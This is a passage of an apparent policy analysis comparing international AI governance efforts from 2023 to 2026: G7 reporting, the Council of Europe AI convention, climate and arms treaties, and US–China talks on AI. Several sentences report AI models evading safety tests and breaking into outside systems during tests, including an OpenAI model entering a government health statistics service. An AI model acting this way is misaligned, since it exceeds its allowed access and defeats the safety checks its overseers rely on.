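The total is a poor measure of how much of the riskiest AI development the framework covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have reported under the new version, but so have the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. A school may benefit from completing the questionnaire, but governments learn nothing about dangerous models from its answers. The OECD chose to include a wide range of organizations, and the G7 ministers have praised it for that.

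The process has lasted partly because the ministers assigned the work. Their December 2023 plan named Italy's coming presidency and gave the OECD, which has permanent staff, a part in the monitoring, whereas the Seoul ministers assigned nobody to draft thresholds. But reporting is also much less demanding for companies than a threshold would be, so even governments that might have blocked a limit on their own developers had little reason to oppose a questionnaire.

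### Paris, May 2026: the ministers' declaration

The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency, and made "secure AI" the first of four priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that criminals or other malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They commended the revised reporting framework and undertook to start discussions, including with members of the international network of testing institutes, on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare.

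This promise is only loosely related to the one on thresholds, and it is weaker. Comparable methods would help governments agree on a threshold later, but the ministers promised only to discuss them. The G7's standard phrase also changed, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" in 2026, when the ministers used "safe" only in the section on protecting children online.

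### Evian, June 2026: lunch with the executives

On 12 June, three days before the leaders' summit at Evian, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) describes the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals. In response, Anthropic shut the models down worldwide without notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026).

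Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding flaws in software. A bank in Frankfurt could use one to find and repair weaknesses in its payment system, but a criminal could use it to find the same weaknesses first. Barring foreign users therefore keeps the models from some attackers and also from allied defenders.

The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on 17 June with about a dozen executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) counts it as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company representatives at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Writing the day before the lunch, Kirton argued that the executives could tell President Trump that the United States needed its allies' help to keep its own computer systems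 secure. This is a good argument for holding such sessions at leaders' level, because a digital minister doesn't have the same chance to persuade a president and can't lift a presidential order.

The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences, but they adopted no text on it. Macron said he expected progress within weeks, according to Bitter. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that the scheme would also give Washington new leverage, since it would decide which allies to trust and what they could use the models for.

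The leaders produced little in writing on AI safety. They adopted nine statements, none devoted to AI, and Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not refer to the Hiroshima process in any of them. The main passage on frontier AI is one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from financial authorities, to share more information "as appropriate". Bitter quotes a further agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but the quoted words don't assign this work to anyone.

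Macron gave a more ambitious account in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), describing a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said, and announced that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The growth statement does not include this platform, and a host's remarks to the press commit the other governments to even less than a chair's statement does. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch had no binding outcomes.

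Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France had built the agenda to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage, including broad rules for digital technology. Leaders could still use their lunch to press Trump on access, which he controlled, but they could not produce a text on safety rules that the American government did not want.

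| Test | Code of conduct, 2023 | Reporting framework, 2025 | Evian paragraph on frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary guidance for companies | Voluntary questionnaire | Political request to ministers and experts |
| Precision | Eleven broad actions, no dates or thresholds | Fixed questions, with yearly updates invited | "Further discuss"; no date |
| Checking | None until 2025, then companies' own reports | The OECD publishes answers without verifying them | None |
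| Delivery | Text finished by 30 October 2023; companies' compliance unknown | 25 reports under version one, 35 under version two | Finance ministers planned crisis exercises in October |

### What the ministers did next

The finance ministers went a little further than the leaders had asked. After they and the central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted that the exercises had no date yet.

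Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had spoken to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The digital ministers held their follow-up to Evian by video on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail the French chair's statement, the G7's most direct text on frontier risks that year. The statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, and measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. It also lists the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that governments should use.

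The ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response if a frontier model caused a sudden and serious problem, but they left it as one option among several and created no new organisation. The G7 currently divides such matters among four groups of officials: one for digital policy, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, one under the finance ministers and one under the foreign ministers. Digital ministers have no authority over the last two. The G7 leaders could have ordered all four groups to work together when they met in Evian, but they only encouraged "further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and the existing groups.

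## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a binding treaty written by officials

While the G7's ministers and leaders worked on a voluntary code, a committee of officials in Strasbourg wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and runs the European Court of Human Rights. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders' video session in Seoul.

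Eight of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, and the EU, also took part in the treaty talks. Their officials produced a treaty, while their leaders produced a declaration without a deadline. The treaty's record since its adoption, and older cases in which leaders did more, make it harder to conclude from this that officials make binding law and leaders do not.

### Five years in committee

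The work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. A second committee replaced it in 2022 and negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters came from all 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states, including Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Another 68 people represented civil society, universities, industry and other groups. The officials finished in March 2024, so the treaty took about five years from the first study to adoption, roughly two of them spent negotiating.

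Leaders had a small part in this. In May 2023 the member states' heads of state and government met in Reykjavik, for the fourth time in the organisation's history, and made finishing the convention a priority. The committee had already been working for more than a year and would probably have continued without them, but a delegation that wanted to stall now had to go against its own leader's stated wish.

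Foreign ministers adopted the convention at their annual meeting, as VOV World reported, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists ten signatories from that day, including Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU. Věra Jourová, who had represented the EU in the Seoul video session, also signed for it in Vilnius, according to Eunews.

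### What states would have to do

The convention obliges governments, not companies, and it covers the whole life of an AI system. Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system to decide whose payments to stop. A government bound by the convention must make sure the office documents the system and gives the people affected enough information to challenge both the decision and the use of the system. Those people must also be able to complain to an authority with the power to act. If the office answers questions through a chatbot, it should tell people that they are not talking to a human.

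The government must also have someone assess the system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat the assessment as circumstances change, and act on the results. It must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it doesn't have to impose one.

These duties use the treaty verb "shall", which none of the Seoul texts used, but officials softened many of them. For example, each state "shall seek to ensure" that people using chatbots know they are talking to an AI, "as appropriate for the context". This legally requires a government only to try, which it can do in many ways. The convention has no numbers, no list of forbidden systems and no dates for particular measures.

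### Companies, armies and laboratories

The hardest dispute in the talks was over how the treaty should apply to private companies. Early drafts treated public and private bodies alike. The United States and several other governments wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and to let each state decide about companies. Under the compromise, the full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose.

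The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. If a private bank's AI system rejected a loan application, a customer in Norway could therefore expect the same protection as someone dealing with the benefits office, while a customer in Ukraine would not yet know what protection to expect.

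A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. Excluding defence was hardly a concession, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already keeps the organisation out of it.

The treaty also exempts research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that the treaty therefore covers the 2026 incidents in which companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. Ordinary laboratory work on a new model would still be exempt.

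Together, these gaps leave much of what worried the ministers in Seoul outside the convention. A government could class a model that helps amateurs make nerve agents as a national security matter, and a developer's tests before release are mostly research. The convention is mainly a treaty about how AI systems treat people, not a binding version of the Seoul promises, which limits how much a comparison of the two can prove.

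### One ratification

By October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, the convention had 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a Council of Europe meeting of foreign ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Two and a half years after its adoption, the first binding international treaty on AI still needs at least four more ratifications and does not yet bind anyone. Until it enters into force, signatories have only a duty not to defeat its purpose, and states that took no part in the drafting, such as Kenya or Singapore, cannot join.

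Part of the delay is ordinary, because careful governments change their laws before they ratify a treaty. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, and gave its officials until the end of 2026 to prepare draft laws for consultation. The EU could ratify first because it had already passed the AI Act, which is stricter than the convention on most points. The EU's ratification is therefore weak evidence that the treaty changes anyone's behaviour.

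Once the treaty is in force, the member governments will monitor it through a Conference of the Parties. Each government will have to report on what it has done within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The conference can make findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change a law. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court automatically hears them. The duty to report to other governments still goes further than what the Seoul leaders accepted.

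The governments clearly accepted weaker rules for companies in exchange for legal force, because the United States would not have signed a treaty that imposed the full duties on its developers. The United States may never ratify the treaty, in which case the drafters weakened it for a government that will not join. A defender of the compromise can answer that it also made signing easier for Britain, Canada and Japan, and that the EU and Norway remained free to do more.

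Legal force can't be the whole reason for the convention's loose wording, though. The non-binding New Delhi Declaration of 2026 was even weaker. With 57 states in the talks, a non-binding text might have been just as vague. The exemptions are better evidence that making the convention binding weakened it, because a government has little reason to exempt national security from a promise it can ignore.

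### Copenhagen 2009 and Paris 2015

Two United Nations climate conferences are a cleaner comparison than Seoul and Strasbourg because they differed mainly in when the leaders arrived. They had nearly the same participants, the same subject and the same rule that a decision passes only if nobody formally objects.

More than a hundred leaders came to Copenhagen in December 2009 for the end of the conference. After two years of work, negotiators had a draft full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On the last day, about two dozen leaders bargained over the text themselves. President Obama then joined a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five settled the main points of the three-page Copenhagen Accord, including how other countries might check developing countries' emission cuts.

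That night the full conference refused to adopt the accord. Several governments that had not been in the room, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected to its content or to the way a small group had written it. The conference only "took note" of the accord, so it did not become a formal decision.

The French hosts of the Paris conference in 2015 did the reverse. About 150 leaders came on the first day, gave short speeches and mostly went home. Negotiators handed over a draft after a week. Ministers, led by the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, spent the second week on the remaining disputes. The conference adopted the Paris Agreement, which is a treaty, on 12 December, and it entered into force less than eleven months later.

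A month before the Copenhagen conference, at a summit in Singapore, several of the leaders had already accepted that a treaty was out of reach. The Danish prime minister was asking for a "politically binding" agreement instead. President Trump has used the term "morally binding", and neither phrase has much legal meaning. The leaders at Copenhagen therefore did not turn a treaty into a declaration. Copenhagen still gives some support to the common view that leaders should open a conference and then leave, since a head of government who bargains in public on the last night has little time and nobody more senior to refer a problem to.

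The accord was also more useful than its reception suggested, because the leaders in Copenhagen struck part of the political bargain that officials later turned into law. Each country set its own emissions target, and rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a goal they met two years late by the OECD's count. A 2010 conference in Mexico adopted most of the accord's content. The Paris negotiators then built their treaty around national targets that governments choose for themselves. Several governments set such targets at the 2021 climate summit, which leaders held by video.

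In Paris too, negotiators weakened the obligations to get a binding treaty. Governments must submit a new climate plan every five years and report on it, but they have no legal duty to reach the targets in their plans. In the final hours, American lawyers noticed a clause under which rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. That duty would probably have required a vote in the Senate, where it had no chance of passing. The hosts changed the verb to "should" and treated the original as a drafting mistake.

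### A treaty that presidents signed

Leaders bargained over the substance of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, and also signed it. American and Soviet experts began talks on long-range nuclear weapons in Geneva in 1982 but made no progress for years. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for two days in Reykjavik. They agreed that each side should keep no more than 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, figures that their advisers had worked out overnight. The meeting then ended without a joint text because the two leaders disagreed over American missile defences.

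The experts needed almost five more years to turn those two figures into a treaty. They had to decide how many warheads to count for a bomber that can carry different loads, how to prove that a missile no longer exists, and which buildings inspectors may enter. The finished treaty was hundreds of pages long. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in Moscow in July 1991.

Five months later the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its obligations in a protocol of May 1992, and the treaty entered into force in 1994. Both Russia and the United States met the limits by the deadline of December 2001. By contrast, the Seoul promise on risk thresholds did not last beyond a British election. The treaty's legal form was not the only reason the limits were met, since the end of the Cold War made the cuts much easier and the United States paid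 for some of the dismantling. But the treaty gave the new governments a specific list of duties to take over.

| Text | Leaders' part | Legal form | Precision | Checking | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention, 2024 | Asked officials to finish it | Treaty, not yet in force | Broad duties; states choose the measures | States report to one another | One ratification by October 2026 |
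| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Bargained on the last day | Political commitment | Sums and dates for money; self-chosen emission targets | Reports and "international consultations" | $100 billion a year reached two years late |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Opened the conference | Treaty in force since 2016 | A plan every five years; self-chosen targets | Reports and expert review, no penalties | Nearly all parties have filed plans, which fall short of the temperature goals |
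| START I, 1991 | Agreed the main limits; signed | Treaty in force 1994–2009 | Numerical limits with a deadline | Inspections on site | Limits met on time |

So whether an agreement is binding does not depend simply on whether leaders or officials produced it. Presidents settled the central numbers of START I, a binding treaty, and signed it. Officials wrote the Seoul Declaration, the G7 code and the New Delhi Declaration, none of which is binding.

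A better predictor is whether governments set out to make a treaty and gave their negotiators years to do it. The climate negotiators had worked since 2011, when governments decided to reach an outcome with legal force by 2015, and the committee in Strasbourg also spent about two years on its text. Leaders at a summit don't have time to draft a treaty, but they can settle the one or two points that block it, as they did in Reykjavik in 1986. Nobody was drafting a treaty in Seoul, so the leaders had no such points to settle.

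### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, a day before the leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland appealed for control of the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include Chancellor Merz of Germany, the prime ministers of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Spain, and the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) listed 21 countries the next day, and the list stayed open.

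The leaders agreed on it without meeting. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre recruited the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message, and that Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." This was even quicker than a video session and left less room to argue about the wording.

The signatories cited AI systems that had recently got round safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they made three demands:

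1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

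The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described the leaders' call as a demand for "binding safety measures". The call itself uses the word "mandatory", not "binding", and applies it to tests within a company's own protocol. The leaders did not name a law or an authority that would make the company run these tests. A developer could make testing mandatory for its engineers and drop the rule the following year.

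The call does poorly on the four tests, partly because it is an appeal and not a promise. It creates no obligation, sets no date and names nobody to check what happens. Its first demand applies to companies that are mostly American or Chinese. The signatories could have promised to require testing before a model goes on sale in their own countries, but they didn't. The call did outline an institution that could verify compliance, which the leaders in Seoul had not come close to doing. Carney had separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

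All of the call's signatories could have accepted legal duties on AI without a new institution. Norway, Canada, Iceland and Moldova had signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, and Australia had helped draft it but had not signed. Ratifying it would not have given them what they were asking for, because the convention largely leaves testing before release unregulated. But a government that takes more than two years to join an existing treaty is unlikely to join a more demanding one quickly.

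Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the list. Their reasons differed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. President Trump, by contrast, told the General Assembly the day after the call appeared that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Security Council took up AI the next day, at France's urging.

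### From the call to a declaration in Paris

Seven weeks later, President Macron brought in some of the missing governments. On 9 November he chaired a meeting of about fifty leaders, executives, researchers and experts at the Élysée Palace, some of them attending by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those online. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

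According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed. Some of the others may not have been invited, so their absence does not show that they changed their minds.

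The declaration refers to the September call by name but drops its boldest parts, mandatory testing before release and an international institution. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and again "as appropriate", and the signatories will look into "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, found the declaration weak, and points out that it sets no shared risk thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for these thresholds by February 2025.

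Some of the declaration's promises are firmer than anything in September, because the people who would have to keep them signed it. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. A researcher could check each of these promises in a year, although the declaration has no deadlines and makes nobody responsible for checking.

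They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This could require much more in France, where the AI Act applies, than in a country without such standards.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain meant to take international AI standards to the G20. The group is attractive because it includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, which makes agreement difficult. Its sherpas could prepare another political declaration within the year. A treaty would almost certainly take longer than Britain's presidency, so Burnham would need the next host to continue the negotiations.

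## Presidents of the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

China was absent from the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, and neither China nor the United States signed the Paris declaration of November 2026. The two countries' presidents have dealt with AI mainly in meetings with each other, all in person. So far these meetings have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue between officials, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and, according only to the American account, an understanding on military AI.

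### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the annual summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government reported the same point in its summary.

The two presidents' sentence on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention warning systems, targeting or the analysis that a leader sees before deciding. Suppose early-warning software misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack and reports that warheads will land in ten minutes. If a president believes the report and orders a nuclear launch, a human has still controlled the decision.

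The leaders also signed nothing. Each government published its own account, and neither suggests that the leaders meant to be legally bound. The promise required no change in United States policy, which had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. China had not joined a similar pledge by the United States, Britain and France that year, so any change was on the Chinese side. Outsiders cannot inspect either country's nuclear command system to see whether the promise made a difference.

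Officials had worked on the subject for a year. Newspapers had predicted a pledge of this kind before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, but the presidents agreed only that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul video session. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went to Beijing that August. Neither government has published a record of who drafted the sentence, but the two presidents probably did not improvise it.

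The timing is the best evidence that the presidents themselves mattered. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later the presidents still agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons.

But Biden had two months left in office. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of the Geneva talks never reached the agenda after President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

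### Beijing, May 2026

Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the way home, he told an interviewer that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University points out that this shifted the talks away from what the two states might do to each other. It also made agreement easier, because neither side had to give anything up. Neither government published an agenda or named a date.

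### Washington, September 2026: the officials went first

Xi returned the visit from 23 to 25 September. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, on the Sunday before. According to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, they agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include a hotline for safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that run out of control.

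China's commerce ministry counted that meeting as the first session of the dialogue. Its spokesman announced on 24 September that the two sides had held it during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials therefore held the session before their presidents announced the dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) note that American officials had also announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

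*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the result. They match almost word for word, which suggests that officials from both sides had agreed on the English text. Both describe the two countries exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and setting up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", but the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

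The two governments disagreed more visibly about the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. In a treaty, two names for the same subject could cause a dispute about its scope. The difference probably does no harm here, but it is odd that the governments gave different accounts of something so easy to settle.

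The presidents made more formal arrangements for military communication than for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The published text on the AI channel mentions no such document.

### What each president said about rules

Trump spoke against global control of AI at the UN General Assembly the day before Xi's visit began. During the visit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi said in his opening remarks that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*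 (2026).

Xi's language is friendlier to regulation, but it didn't commit China to any particular rule. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe and both value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. A channel for incidents suits both governments because it doesn't slow either country's developers.

### How the incident channel would have to work

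OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If one of its models did the same to a Chinese service, OpenAI would first have to notice and tell the American government. Someone in Washington would have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report to Beijing, and then know whom to call. The person who answered would have to believe that a company's test had gone wrong and that American intelligence had not staged it. The two sides would then need some idea of what to do, such as shutting the model down or handing over its logs.

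EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public materials on who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. The governments may have agreed on more in private, and they have good reasons to keep a telephone number secret. It is harder to justify keeping the definition of an incident secret, since companies would need it to know what to report.

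Washington and Moscow reached more concrete agreements during the Cold War. In June 1963, their negotiators in Geneva signed a memorandum on the first hotline, with an annex that specified the route of the telegraph cable and a backup radio circuit. In 1971, their foreign ministers signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. Both texts specified what officials had to do, and no president signed either. But the hotline memorandum came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the AI channel was only ten weeks old in early December 2026, so its lack of a published text isn't yet strong evidence against it.

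A hotline doesn't guarantee that a call will be answered. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined to take a call after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had listed neither subject. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the next session, though on 24 November an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place.

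The officials may have met without announcing it. Bessent said in September that they would talk again in Shenzhen, where APEC leaders were due to meet, and he was there with Trump. But the two governments were more open about trade. The Board of Trade, which they set up after the May summit, met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

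If the dialogue continues, Bessent and He will probably lead it, since they held the first session. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Trade negotiators meet often, which is an advantage, but they may be less qualified to judge how to test an AI model. With them in charge, a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

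### Shenzhen, November 2026: "any" decision or only "major" ones

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it, including that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a human.

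The two versions of the promise are very different. Both navies have had guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would require a person to take part in each decision to fire them. The second would not restrict these guns, or a great many drones, as long as a commander had started the operation.

China's account does not make clear which version the presidents meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control of the technology, but it does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or an agreement on military use. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons was firmer because both governments published it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in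 charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The presidents had not moved closer on regulation. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the APEC meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the two men met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

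| Test | Nuclear sentence, 2024 | AI dialogue, 2026 | Incident channel, 2026 | Military AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment in two separate accounts | Political commitment in two separate accounts | Political commitment; no public text | An American minister's report of what the presidents agreed |
| Precision | One decision, the use of nuclear weapons | A session by, or in, November | No date, office or definition of an incident | "Any" decisions or "major" operations |
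| Checking | None | None, though outsiders can ask whether it met | None | None |
| Delivery | Outsiders cannot observe it | One session in September; none announced for November | No public sign of a working channel by early December | Too vague and too recent to judge |

### Did it take two presidents?

Officials in either country would have trouble starting such talks on their own. Telling a rival about a failure in their own AI industry involves intelligence, defence and trade, and a treasury secretary has authority over only one of those. The dates fit this view. Officials met in Geneva after the presidents agreed to talks in 2023, stopped meeting after the US administration changed, and resumed after the presidents met in Beijing. Similarly, China cut several military contacts in August 2022 and agreed to restore them when Xi met Biden the next year.

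The dates don't prove that the presidents brought about the AI dialogue, because the technology changed over the same period. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Bessent described one new language model as "a step change" in power. Trade officials were also already meeting regularly and might have raised the subject anyway. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said Trump directed the dialogue, but ministers routinely credit the president.

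The presidents' September talks fit the view that an agreement to talk leaves the substance to officials. Bessent and He had agreed on the dialogue and the hotline four days earlier. The presidents added publicity and their approval, but they set no deadline for opening the hotline and did not say which incidents it should cover.

The presidents were probably necessary in May but contributed much less in September. Some of the remaining work still requires them. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's network, a duty officer in Washington could not decide alone to tell Beijing, and the Chinese might find the intrusion and draw their own conclusion before the question reached the president. The channel would work much faster if both presidents authorized their officials in advance to report certain kinds of incident, including embarrassing ones, but neither is known to have done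 so.

Even a fast channel would be useful only after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump would find that harder to accept than a hotline, since it could mean new duties for American companies.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the remaining business for that meeting is the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

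## Virtual leaders' summits on the pandemic and on climate

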